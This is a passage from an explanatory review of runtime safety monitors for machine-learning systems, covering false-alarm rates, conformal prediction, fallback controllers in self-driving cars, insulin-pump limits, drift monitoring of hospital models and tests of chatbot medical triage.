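One in five of the undamaged landing images produced a wrong answer. In driving, dangerous moments are much rarer, which makes alarms harder to trust. If a share p of all camera frames is dangerous, and a monitor has detection rate c and false alarm rate f, the share of its alarms that are real is

p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose 1 frame in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of the dangerous frames and raises false alarms on 1% of the others. In 10 million frames, it catches 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and raises 99,999 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 1,050 is real.

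On most benchmarks this monitor would be excellent, with an AUROC of around 97% or better. But its false alarm rate is 1 frame in 100, so in a car that processes ten frames a second, it would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. For half of its alarms to be real, that rate would have to fall to about 1 frame in 105,000, or one false alarm in nearly three hours of driving.

Precision can therefore be much lower in use than in a laboratory. For vertical blur, the weld monitor had a detection rate of 90% and a precision of 68%. If half of the test images were badly blurred, its false alarm rate was about 42%. In a factory where only 1 image in 100 was that blurred, about 2% of the alarms would be correct.

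The usual remedy is to require the monitor to raise an alarm on several frames in a row. If it required three, and the monitor's errors on successive frames were unrelated, false alarms would fall from 1 in 100 frames to 1 in a million. The monitor would still catch a danger lasting three frames about 86% of the time. But successive frames are nearly identical, so the monitor's errors on them are usually related. If a strange shadow triggers a false alarm on one frame, it will probably do so on the next. If the chance of that were 90% each time, the false alarm rate would fall only from 1% to 0.81%.

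Waiting for two extra frames at ten frames a second adds 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 44 mph travels about 4 metres. Uber added a one-second delay before emergency braking because of false alarms, and at the same speed a car travels about 20 metres in that time.

Another justification for persistence is that brief errors are often harmless. Kaakai and Raffi argue that a single wrong output shouldn't cause an accident in a well-designed system, and that lasting errors are more dangerous. They propose monitors that look back for recent repeated errors and ahead for worrying trends, but had not yet tested those parts.

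Another remedy is to require two different monitors to agree before raising an alarm. If their errors were unrelated, two monitors like the one in the example would raise a false alarm on 1 frame in 10,000 and catch 90% of the dangerous frames. About 1 alarm in 12 would then be real. The landing study instead rejected an image if any one of its monitors flagged it, which catches more errors but also produces more false alarms.

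A milder response also makes false alarms easier to tolerate. For example, a car could slow slightly at a moderate score and stop only at a high one. Christensen and colleagues suggest such graded warnings for their method. False alarms are less of a problem for ODD monitors, because the conditions they check tend to change slowly. A rainfall limit may produce one alarm for a whole storm, whereas a camera monitor makes a new decision on every frame.

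### Unusual inputs and dangerous ones

Better thresholds can't fix a monitor that measures the wrong thing. Ferreira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge monitors by how well they detect wrong answers rather than unusual inputs, because many unusual inputs are harmless and some familiar ones cause errors.

The landing study supports them on both points. On the undamaged test images, the OOD monitor accepted as normal 80% of the images that the network got wrong. In heavy fog, the network was still correct on 71% of the images, but the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. Models also make errors on familiar street scenes, as they do on familiar ImageNet images. On Cityscapes, a standard test in which models label every part of a street scene, the best model in Ferreira and colleagues' survey scored 84.5% for how closely its labelled areas matched the real ones.

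Defenders of OOD detectors reply that nobody has evidence that the model works on inputs unlike its training data. A correct answer there may be luck, so they consider it reasonable to reject such inputs as a precaution, without waiting for a sign of error. Waiting can be a mistake: under heavy noise, the error monitor gave almost no warning even though the network was wrong four times out of five. Dario and colleagues add that badly damaged images are rare in practice, so rejecting nearly all of them does little harm. That is plausible for a faulty camera but less so for fog, which is common at some airports.

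How cautious a monitor should be depends on what happens after it rejects an input. A pilot who is ready to land by hand loses little if the monitor rejects a foggy image that the system would have read correctly. A driverless car on a freeway has nobody to take over, and a false alarm could make it stop in its lane. The car's monitor therefore needs some way to determine whether the unusual thing in an image matters, as well as to detect that the image is unusual.

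## Experiments on monitors that predict violations and trigger a fallback

A monitor can determine whether an unusual object matters by predicting how the car will respond to it. If the car is on course to pass a branch in the road with a metre to spare, the monitor doesn't need to raise an alarm, however rare branches were in the training data.

Lin and colleagues tested this idea on their pole-and-cart problem. They trained a controller in one simulated setting, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of the new settings, the pole and cart stayed well within their limits even though their movements were very unlike those in training, so an OOD detector would have raised false alarms.

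### From forecast to alarm

Several times a second, a predictive monitor uses a trained network to predict the next few positions and speeds from the last few. It then calculates the forecast's robustness score, which is the smallest predicted margin to the constraint. It subtracts an allowance for forecasting error and raises an alarm if the result is zero or less.

Suppose a model car has to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls, and the network predicts distances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.5 metres over the next five steps. The smallest predicted distance is 0.2 metres above the limit, so the monitor raises an alarm if its allowance for forecast error is 0.25 metres, but not if it is 0.15 metres. A longer forecast would give the car more time to react, but forecasts usually get less accurate further ahead, so it would need a larger allowance and cause more false alarms.

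Engineers can set this allowance by conformal prediction, which some uncertainty monitors also use. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applied it to forecasts of this kind. Engineers record how far the network overestimated the margin in each run that they kept out of training. With 99 runs and a 5% error target, they sort the 99 errors and use the 95th smallest as the allowance. If a new run resembles the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the allowance. This works for any network, but a poor one will need a large allowance. With fewer than 19 runs, the method can't give a finite allowance at the 5% level.

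The 95% is an average over all runs. Suppose 90% of runs are on straight roads and 10% are on sharp bends. If the allowance is too small in 1% of the runs on straight roads and 41% of the runs on sharp bends, it is too small in 5% of runs overall. A driver on a sharp bend would then have much less protection than the 95% average implies.

The guarantee is also weak when violations are rare, because it limits missed violations to 5% of all runs, rather than 5% of the runs that contain a violation. If only 1 run in 100 contains a violation, a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet the target. For rare violations, engineers need either a much stricter target, which requires many more calibration runs, or a direct test of how many violations the monitor catches.

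### When the calibration runs no longer fit

The ranking argument fails in unfamiliar conditions, where the 95th smallest of the old errors may be too small to bound the new ones. Robust conformal prediction adds a margin to cover a limited amount of change in conditions, but engineers have to know the limit in advance.

*Adaptive* conformal prediction adjusts the allowance as the system runs. Lin and colleagues aimed for an allowance that was too small 10% of the time. At each step, their monitor updates a working error rate:

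next rate = current rate + 0.005 × (0.10 − e)

where e is 1 if the allowance has just proved too small and 0 if it was large enough. A lower rate makes the monitor choose a larger allowance. Each miss lowers the rate by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes balance one miss, and the long-run share of misses settles at 10%.

This holds however conditions change, but only over many steps. With these settings, the share of misses over T steps is at most 10% plus 21/T, which is 20.5% over 200 steps and 11% over 2,100. Misses can also cluster. In Lin and colleagues' simulations, the share of cars keeping the constraint dropped suddenly when they reached difficult places such as sharp corners. Because the monitor can check a forecast only after the predicted steps have passed, it may discover a serious error only after the car has crashed.

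A larger allowance also means more false alarms. Lin and colleagues added *incremental learning* to limit these. The monitor saves the stretches of driving it forecast badly, groups similar ones and trains an extra network on each group. While the car is driving, it chooses the network whose training data best match the car's recent movements.

They tested the combination on two simulated cars. A small racing car drove around a square of corridors 1.5 metres wide, steering by 21 laser readings, and had to stay 0.3 metres from the walls. To create unfamiliar conditions, they removed some readings or added noise. The other car was trained on a track with one other vehicle, then tested with up to five. The table shows the share of violations each monitor caught, followed by the share of its alarms that were correct.

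| Allowance for error | Five laser readings missing | Heavy laser noise | Up to five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% / 100% | 79% / 97% | 82% / 71% |
| Ordinary conformal | 56% / 85% | 90% / 79% | 90% / 67% |
| Robust conformal | 45% / 87% | 63% / 87% | 77% / 71% |
| Adaptive | 56% / 92% | 96% / 61% | 97% / 54% |
| Adaptive with incremental learning | 94% / 76% | 98% / 79% | 98% / 59% |

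The full method caught the most violations in all three conditions and raised its alarms almost as early as a five-step forecast allows. The robust version did poorly because conditions had changed more than it can handle.

However, the monitor in the last row had already learned from runs with the same kind of disturbance. The row above it better shows how the monitor would perform on a new kind of disturbance. There, with five readings missing, the adaptive monitor caught only 56% of violations, no more than the ordinary one. The monitor also had the error-free position data it requires, so the laser faults impaired only the controller.

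### Predicting when a component is unreliable

Forecasting a car's path requires a model of how the car moves. A simpler approach is to predict how well one component is likely to work and limit the car accordingly. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues at York and Oxford, 2024) applies this approach to a network that reads speed-limit signs.

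They took 4,110 photographs of German signs and applied five levels of haze and five of blur in every combination, which gave 25 sets of images. The network read 98% of the original signs correctly. They measured its accuracy on each degraded set and assigned the set to one of three responses:

- At 70% or better, the car drives normally. This covered 15 of the sets.
- Between 40% and 70%, the car limits its top speed, which gives it more time to gather images. This covered seven.
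- Below 40%, the car stops or hands over to a human. This covered three.

Vardal and colleagues then trained a second network to choose the response based on a single image. It chose correctly for 92% of the test images, whereas always answering "drive normally" would have been right for 60%. The test was fairly easy, though, because they shuffled the degraded images before dividing them, so versions of the same photograph could appear in both the training and the test data. The haze and blur also came in the same few strengths in both.

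The monitor also doesn't predict whether the sign network has misread a particular sign. It can correctly output "drive normally" while the network misreads a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. The 70% threshold, which Vardal and colleagues chose as an example, would let a car drive normally while misreading almost three signs in ten. A stricter threshold would slow or stop the car more often, and Vardal and colleagues warn that people might then switch the monitor off.

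### How a better driver can make a monitor less useful

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) showed in a simulation that testing a controller and its monitor separately can give badly wrong estimates of how often a car will crash. Engineers would like to test them separately and combine the results. If the controller alone would crash once in 1,000 km and the monitor prevents 90% of crashes, they would expect the car to crash once in 10,000 km. After improving the controller, they would measure only its new crash rate and assume that the monitor still prevents 90% of crashes.

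Suppose a controller would have 100 crashes over some distance without a monitor. In 80 of them, it runs into a slower vehicle ahead, and the monitor prevents 90% of those. In the other 20, a pedestrian steps out from the side, and the monitor prevents only 20%. After more training, the controller handles slower vehicles much better but passes parked cars faster.

| | Before training | After training |
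|---|---|---|
| Crashes into slower vehicles, without the monitor | 80 | 20 |
| Crashes with pedestrians, without the monitor | 20 | 30 |
| Crashes that the monitor prevents | 72 + 4 = 76 | 18 + 6 = 24 |
| Crashes that still happen | 24 | 26 |

The controller now has half as many crashes on its own, but the car with its monitor has slightly more, and the share of crashes that the monitor prevents has fallen from 76% to 48%. The car is more dangerous because the controller now causes more pedestrian crashes, which the monitor is bad at preventing. The lower share alone would not have made the car more dangerous. If pedestrian crashes had stayed at 20, the monitor would have prevented only 55% of all crashes, but 18 would have remained, fewer than before.

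Terrosi and colleagues tested a monitor on a neural network that drove a simulated car through a town. The monitor, which used no machine learning, measured the distance and relative speed of obstacles with a laser sensor and braked when the car got too close. The researchers saved the neural network at five stages of training and gave each version the same 2,400 trips, divided equally among four levels of traffic. They first ran each trip without the monitor. If it ended in a crash, they replayed it exactly and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds.

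The next table compares the second and fifth versions, which crashed least without the monitor.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Share prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | Second | 0.48 | 73% | 0.130 |
| | Fifth | 0.32 | 54% | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
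| | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |
| Twice both | Second | 0.74 | 74% | 0.192 |
| | Fifth | 0.55 | 60% | 0.220 |

The fifth version of the controller drove better alone at every level of traffic, but the controller and monitor together crashed more. In traffic with twice as many vehicles, the controller's own crash rate fell by 26%, while the combined system's rose by 18%. A prediction based on the monitor's performance with the second version, assuming nothing had changed, would have been an average of 0.107 crashes per km for the fifth, but the actual average was 0.174.

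The fall in the monitor's effectiveness is too large to be due to chance. The rise in the whole car's crash rate is less certain. It occurred at all four levels, but each level had only 600 trips, and the 4% rise in light traffic could easily be due to chance. The versions also came from a single course of training. The car did get safer over the full training, since the fifth version with its monitor crashed less than the first. Even the best version crashed about once every 3.5 km in light traffic without the monitor, so the figures don't apply to commercial cars. Terrosi and colleagues present them as proof that the effect can occur, and make no claim about how common it is.

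These experiments suggest that engineers must retest the controller and monitor together whenever the controller changes, which is expensive for a company that updates its software often. A Simplex design with a backup proved safe avoids this retesting as long as its assumptions hold, because the proof covers any main controller.

The experiment also did not account for the harm a monitor can cause. The monitor could brake only when a crash was two seconds away, so it never caused a crash by stopping suddenly in front of another car. Its false alarm rate was between 0.4% and 1%, which at ten frames a second means one false alarm every 10 to 25 seconds on average, although several in a row may have had the same cause.

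### Stopping in time and in the right place

An alarm can be correct and still come too late. In the driving simulations for his thesis, Cluitmans therefore counted the collisions that remained after the car braked, as well as the monitor's errors. For a stationary obstacle, the warning must come at least

t + v/(2b)

seconds before impact, where t is the response time, v is the speed and b is the braking rate. With a response time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs 1.5 seconds at 50 km/h (31 mph) and 2.6 seconds at 65 mph. On ice, where it might manage only 1 m/s², it needs more than 7 seconds even at 50 km/h. If the fallback is a person who takes five seconds to respond, the warning at 65 mph has to come about 7 seconds ahead on a dry road.

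A car that stops in time may still be in a dangerous place. Engineers call the stable state at the end of a fallback a *minimal risk condition*. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that a car has to assess the risks around it before choosing how and where to stop. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), the hard shoulder usually carries the least risk on a motorway. A car that has stopped in a lane should try to rejoin the traffic or reach the shoulder, but the fault that caused the stop may prevent this.

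A stop can also endanger people far from the car. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026 a robotaxi reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance. A test that counts only collisions would score both incidents as successes.

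*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for evaluating a monitor. *Safety gain* is the danger the monitor removes, *residual hazard* is the danger that remains, and *availability cost* is the useful work the system loses when the monitor intervenes. Terrosi and colleagues measured crashes prevented and crashes remaining, but not how much the false alarms would have delayed the car.

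### From alarm to recovery

Two recent simulation studies cover the whole sequence from the first sign of danger to the return to normal driving. *Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) added a monitor and a backup driver to three neural networks that drive from camera images. The monitor forecasts the next three seconds and checks for a collision, a missed stop signal or a car stuck where it shouldn't be. For the first two hazards, the backup takes over when four of the last five checks find a problem. It follows simple rules for keeping its distance and can steer round obstacles. The network gets control back after 20 clear checks in a row.

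With the monitor, the share of 220 short routes that the cars completed without a violation rose from about 15% to 37%. Collisions per km fell by 51% and dangerous stalls by 75%. On 20 longer routes, no car finished without a violation, whether or not the monitor was used.

The monitor caught 94% of violations, but collisions fell by only half, partly because the cars got further along their routes and met more hazards. The forecasts and the backup must also have failed at times. When Wang and colleagues gave the monitor perfect information about the car's surroundings, collisions fell by 57%, only slightly more. They also offer a proof that the car stays safe if its perception and its model of motion are accurate. Even with perfect perception, the cars had about four collisions per km, so either vehicles didn't move as the model assumed or the collisions were of a kind the proof doesn't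 cover.

About 36% of the takeovers were unnecessary. These disrupt the journey less than an emergency stop would, because the backup keeps driving, though it aims for only 72% of the speed limit. Wang and colleagues tried other alarm rules with one of the networks on ten routes. Taking over after a single bad check caught every violation, but 70% of the takeovers were unnecessary and only three routes succeeded. Waiting for eight bad checks out of ten caught half the violations, and two routes succeeded. The four-out-of-five rule caught every violation, and six routes succeeded. Ten routes are too few to make the exact numbers reliable, but the results suggest that both too many and too few alarms can make a route fail.

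Delay would matter more on a real road. Each check took about 0.37 seconds, mostly to build a picture of the scene from the cameras, so four in a row would take about 1.5 seconds. If the car then braked at 7 m/s², a three-second forecast would give enough warning at 50 km/h, where the car needs 2.5 seconds, but not at 65 mph, where it needs about 3.5. The backup's speed formula uses a braking rate of 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can achieve on a dry road.

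*AutoAgent0* (2026) measures what each part of such a system contributes. A rule-based checker scores the paths that a driving network proposes and rejects unsafe ones. If it rejects them all, the car either brakes or uses a vision-language model, a general AI model that interprets images and text, to choose a manoeuvre such as waiting, reversing or going round. The checker must approve the manoeuvre before the car performs it. The table shows the effect of adding the parts one at a time on routes with unusual hazards.

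| System | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 0.445 | 63% |
| With checker and braking | 0.095 | 60% |
| With better detection of objects | 0.050 | 74% |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 0.145 | 83% |

The checker and braking prevented nearly four-fifths of the collisions, but slightly fewer journeys succeeded because some cars stopped and never restarted. Better detection improved both figures by finding missed road users and removing false detections, though the fallback still started about 54 times per km. Recovery manoeuvres reduced that to 20 times per km and got more cars to their destinations, but collisions nearly tripled because pulling out round an obstacle is riskier than staying still. The choice between the last two systems depends on how much danger a stationary car causes, which collisions per route only partly measures.

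The study also tried simpler monitors with the same driving network. Braking by the RSS safe-distance rule reduced successful routes from 64% to 56%, and slowing down when the network seemed uncertain reduced them to 46%. In one test, the uncertainty warning didn't last for the three updates it needed to take effect, and the car hit a pedestrian. In another, the RSS monitor correctly signaled the car to brake as animals crossed the road, but the system chose the original plan because it had a higher score, and the car hit them. This is a poor test of RSS, which doesn't let a higher-scoring plan replace its proper response, but it does show that a correct alarm can fail to prevent a collision if the rest of the software can overrule it.

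A more serious problem with the recovery manoeuvres is that the vision-language model typically took more than four seconds to answer, and the simulator paused while it did. A real car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 58 metres in that time. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its results don't show the system would protect a car during such a delay, and that a real car would need separate, fast safety controls that keep working while the model chooses a manoeuvre.

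## Tests of medical systems and their monitors

Researchers can run the same trip in a driving simulator with and without a monitor and know within minutes whether the car crashed. Few medical systems can be tested this way. Automated insulin delivery comes closest, because a sensor measures the patient's glucose every five minutes and soon shows whether a dose was right. With most other medical AI, hospitals find out weeks later or never whether the output was correct, so they have to watch for indirect signs of trouble.

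### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes can wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, with a program that adjusts the dose day and night without anyone's approval. This is the closest thing in medicine to a self-driving car, although most systems still require the wearer to enter meals.

Control-IQ, from the American company Tandem, forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead. With its standard settings, it responds as follows.

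| Forecast glucose (mg/dL) | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Suspends background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces it |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps to the wearer's usual rate |
| Above 160 | Increases it |
| Above 180 | Can also give a correction dose, at most once an hour |

The correction dose is only 60% of what the standard calculation recommends. Together with the hourly limit, this restricts the harm a single bad forecast can cause.

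Suspending insulin helps even when the pump doesn't forecast low glucose. *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013) tested a pump that stops insulin for up to two hours once measured glucose falls to a set limit. In a trial of 247 people prone to low glucose at night, those with this feature had about 32% fewer night-time episodes than those without it.

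Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested Control-IQ itself in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. Among the 112 people who used it, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71%, while it stayed at 59% among the 56 with an ordinary pump and sensor. The Control-IQ group also spent less time below 70. One person in that group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by lack of insulin, after the tube that carries insulin into the body failed. Limiting the doses the program orders can't prevent that kind of accident.

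These insulin-dosing systems use little machine learning. Control-IQ's controller is a hand-designed formula based on a model of how insulin lowers glucose. Some rivals adapt more to the wearer. Insulet's Omnipod 5 revises its estimate of the wearer's daily insulin needs at each pump change, and Beta Bionics' iLet starts with only the wearer's body weight and then adjusts its doses. Both systems tune some of the numbers in a formula that engineers wrote.

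In *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas*, Kovatchev, Castillo and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to imitate an existing insulin controller. Fifteen adults used each version for 20 hours in a hotel. Their blood glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original, and there were no serious adverse events. By the rule of three, 300 hours on the network without a serious event shows only that the rate is below one per 100 hours, or about one every four days of use. A network that occasionally ordered a dangerous dose could easily have passed this test, which is a good reason to keep fixed limits on its doses.

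A separate monitor can also look for dangerous doses. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) built one in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*. They wrote rules in signal temporal logic that describe when a dose is unsafe, for example when the controller adds insulin while glucose is low and falling. The form of the rules is fixed, but the monitor learns the thresholds for each patient from simulated runs with deliberate faults. It scored up to 1.4 times as high as simpler monitors on a measure that combines detection rate and precision. But its corrections prevented the hazard in only 54% of cases.

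### Outcomes that arrive late or never

An insulin system can check its forecast after half an hour, but a forecast that a patient will die within two weeks can take two weeks to check. If software clears a scan, doctors may never do the further test that would reveal a missed tumour. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, that true answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers monitor changes in the data instead.

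*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows that late outcome data can delay or prevent a monitor's alarm. The simulated monitor raises an alarm when a model's precision drops by more than 5%, and the data change over 20 steps lasting about 34 days. The alarm came several steps late when outcomes arrived a week late, and it never came when they arrived a month late, because by the end of the test the monitor had outcomes for only the first few days. A delay of months is realistic in mental health, where the outcome may be whether a person eventually seeks treatment.

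Treatment causes a further problem that is rare in driving. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without treatment, 80 of the 100 would deteriorate, as would 20 of the other 900. Staff treat everyone the model flags, which prevents 60 of those 80 deteriorations.

| | Staff ignore the alerts | Staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
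| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Alerts that appear correct | 80% | 20% |
| Deteriorations the model appears to catch | 80% | 50% |

The model's predictions are identical in both columns, and 60 patients are better off in the second. But a monitor that compared predictions with outcomes would report that the model's performance had collapsed. If the model were then retrained on the new records, it would learn that patients like these usually do well and stop flagging them, and staff would stop treating them early.

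The bias can also make a model look better than it is. If an alert prompts doctors to order more tests, they will find more disease among flagged patients than among equally ill patients whom the model missed.

A hospital could test the model without bias by hiding its alerts for randomly selected patients, but withholding a warning that probably helps is hard to justify. It can also run the model silently before launch, which gives a baseline unaffected by the alerts, though that baseline slowly goes out of date. Or it can introduce the alerts on randomly chosen wards first and compare patient outcomes there with those on the other wards. This measures whether the alerts help without anyone having to judge which alerts were correct.

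### Drift on a control chart

Hospitals can also monitor things that don't depend on the outcome, such as who the patients are and how often the model reports a finding. They start with a reference period in which the model worked acceptably, choose a statistic, and plot it on a *control chart* with limits that normal variation should rarely cross.

Suppose software reports a certain finding in 10% of chest X-rays, and a hospital takes 400 a week. The weekly share will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. A control chart with limits at three standard deviations raises an alarm when the share falls below 5.5% or rises above 14.5%. A jump to 20% would almost certainly trigger an alarm in the first week, but a rise to 12% would take about four months on average to trigger one.

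A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart usually detects small, lasting changes faster. It adds up small deviations until the total passes a limit, which makes it good at catching subtle and gradual shifts, according to the review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025).

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used CUSUM charts on two commercial chest X-ray products at two trusts in the NHS, the UK's public health service. For each X-ray, they estimated from the patient's age and sex the probability p that the software would report a given finding. To look for a doubling of the odds, the standard chart updates its score like this:

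new score = old score + ln(2/(1 + p)) if the software reports the finding

new score = old score − ln(1 + p) if it doesn't

The score resets to zero whenever it would turn negative. If p is 0.1, a reported finding adds about 0.60 and its absence subtracts about 0.10. While the software behaves as before, the score tends to fall towards zero. If the odds double, the score rises by about 0.03 per X-ray on average, so it would take roughly 100 X-rays to reach a limit of 3. A higher limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection. Luis and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs of stable software for each finding and set the limit so that about 5% of runs crossed it by chance.

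On 898 X-rays from one trust, the charts signalled four changes, three in one product and one in the other. These may all be false alarms. If each product reported 20 findings, and each finding had one chart for increases and one for decreases, there would be 80 charts, and a 5% false alarm rate would produce about four signals even if nothing had changed. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't correct for running many charts. The results also can't show how quickly the charts would detect a real fault, because the companies didn't update their software during the study and nobody introduced a known fault. There were no such results for the other trust, because the monitoring platform kept raw data for only 30 days and the researchers tried to extract it too late. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

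### Harmful shifts in seven hospitals

Real patient records show that data shifts can do harm. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied 143,049 patients on general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. The researchers trained a model to predict death in hospital within two weeks. Each day, their monitor compared the model's outputs for patients from the previous 14 days with its outputs for a reference group, so it didn't need data on which patients had died.

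The monitor detected shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, and again in April 2020 during the first wave of COVID-19. It detected no shift when two hospitals upgraded a third test. The changes in test ordering hurt the model's performance most for some groups of patients. Among those with respiratory disease, for example, its AUROC fell by 12 percentage points. A hospital that tracked only the overall AUROC could have missed this drop.

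The article gives no detection delay or false alarm rate, but its settings allow a rough estimate of the latter. Subasri and colleagues got the best results from retraining when they used a significance threshold of 0.01 to detect shifts. A daily test at that threshold would raise a false alarm on about 1% of days, or four days a year, often in clusters because successive 14-day windows contain mostly the same patients. The article reports that retraining after each detected shift raised the AUROC by 44 percentage points over an unchanged model during the pandemic. This looks like a misprint, because the maximum AUROC is 100%, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 56%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

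The available figures on detection delay come from a simulation and a single case. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used a CUSUM chart to monitor simulated patients for a widening gap in error rates between groups. The chart caught 40 of 48 shifts, after about 3,000 patients on average, and raised 27 false alarms. At that average, a hospital that assessed 50 patients a day would take about two months to detect a shift. Misses and false alarms depended much more on which random set of patients the program had generated than on the disease. An alarm threshold that works at one hospital may therefore fail at another, although synthetic data can't show how often.

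Clalit, a large Israeli health service, uses a model to decide which chronic patients need a nurse's attention soonest. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that a laboratory changed its test kit in March 2023, and that Clalit's monitor detected the shift in results in mid-2023. The test had little weight in the model, so the risk scores changed little. If the test had carried more weight, nurses could have spent about three months visiting the wrong patients first.

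Disagreement between staff and software is another signal that doesn't require a confirmed diagnosis. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes tracking it with a CUSUM chart when one AI system judges another's work, such as consultation notes, and clinicians audit a sample of the judgements. A rise in disagreement could mean that the judge has changed, or only that the patients have. The paper also recommends that if the judge blocks unsafe outputs or directs urgent cases, the hospital should check what will replace it before switching it off.

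Falling disagreement between doctors and software can be a bad sign too. At one of the trusts in Luis and colleagues' study, junior doctors accepted the software's reading about 70% of the time at first and just over 80% after ten sessions. They may have learned when to trust it, or they may have stopped checking carefully, but the study can't show which without the true diagnoses.

### A second opinion on each scan

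A drift chart can alert a hospital to a problem with its software, but not to an error on a particular patient's scan. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested a monitor that checks every scan. The Stanford group trained five networks to look for bleeding in the brain and compared their answers with those of an FDA-cleared commercial detector. The monitor needs nothing from the detector except its answer, so a hospital can use it without access to the product's internals. The table gives the results for 2,919 scans.

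| The five networks | Detector right | Detector wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed with the detector | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Raising an alarm at any disagreement would catch 77% of the detector's errors, but it would flag 45% of all scans, and about two-thirds of those alarms would be false. Fang and colleagues therefore used stricter rules. The monitor raised an alarm only if at least three of the five networks disagreed when the detector found a bleed, or if all five disagreed when it found none.

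With these rules, the monitor's usefulness depended on how common bleeding was. For reported bleeds, false alarms stayed below 1% at every prevalence tested, and correcting the flagged errors would have improved accuracy by 5% to 38% in relative terms. For scans the detector called clear, the monitor was useful where 30% of patients had a bleed, as in an emergency department. Where only 5% did, the false alarm rate was 1.4% and accuracy gained only 0.4%, so an outpatient clinic might do better not to use the monitor on those scans.

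In the 138 cases where all six networks were wrong, the bleed was usually very faint, or something else in the image closely resembled one. These scans are hard for all the networks, so adding more of the same kind may not help much. They are also the errors a radiologist would be most likely to miss by checking less carefully whenever the networks agreed.

### Chatbots and emergencies

When someone describes symptoms to a chatbot, there is usually no clinician to catch a mistake. The main danger is *under-triage*, advising less urgent care than the person needs. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published a test of it the next month in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases and gave the chatbot 16 versions of each, varying details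 such as the patient's race and whether a relative had played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department.

In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of seeking emergency care. That figure drew wide attention, but it is not the chatbot's error rate for emergencies in general, because the 64 responses came from only four cases, covering severe asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, all 128 responses were correct. The chatbot seems to have recognised classic emergencies but underestimated conditions that were still getting worse.

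How researchers ask the question also affects the results. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four cases to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. The table shows how often the models under-triaged.

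| | Answer as a single letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Wording like a patient's own | 21% | 50% |

With patient-style wording, every prose answer counted as under-triage was in the category "within 24 to 48 hours". Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go straight to an emergency department if a blood test was high or they couldn't do one. A clinician who reviewed two of them considered them safe. A real patient could also reply with the blood test result, which none of these evaluations allowed. But a patient may act on only the first half of a long conditional answer.

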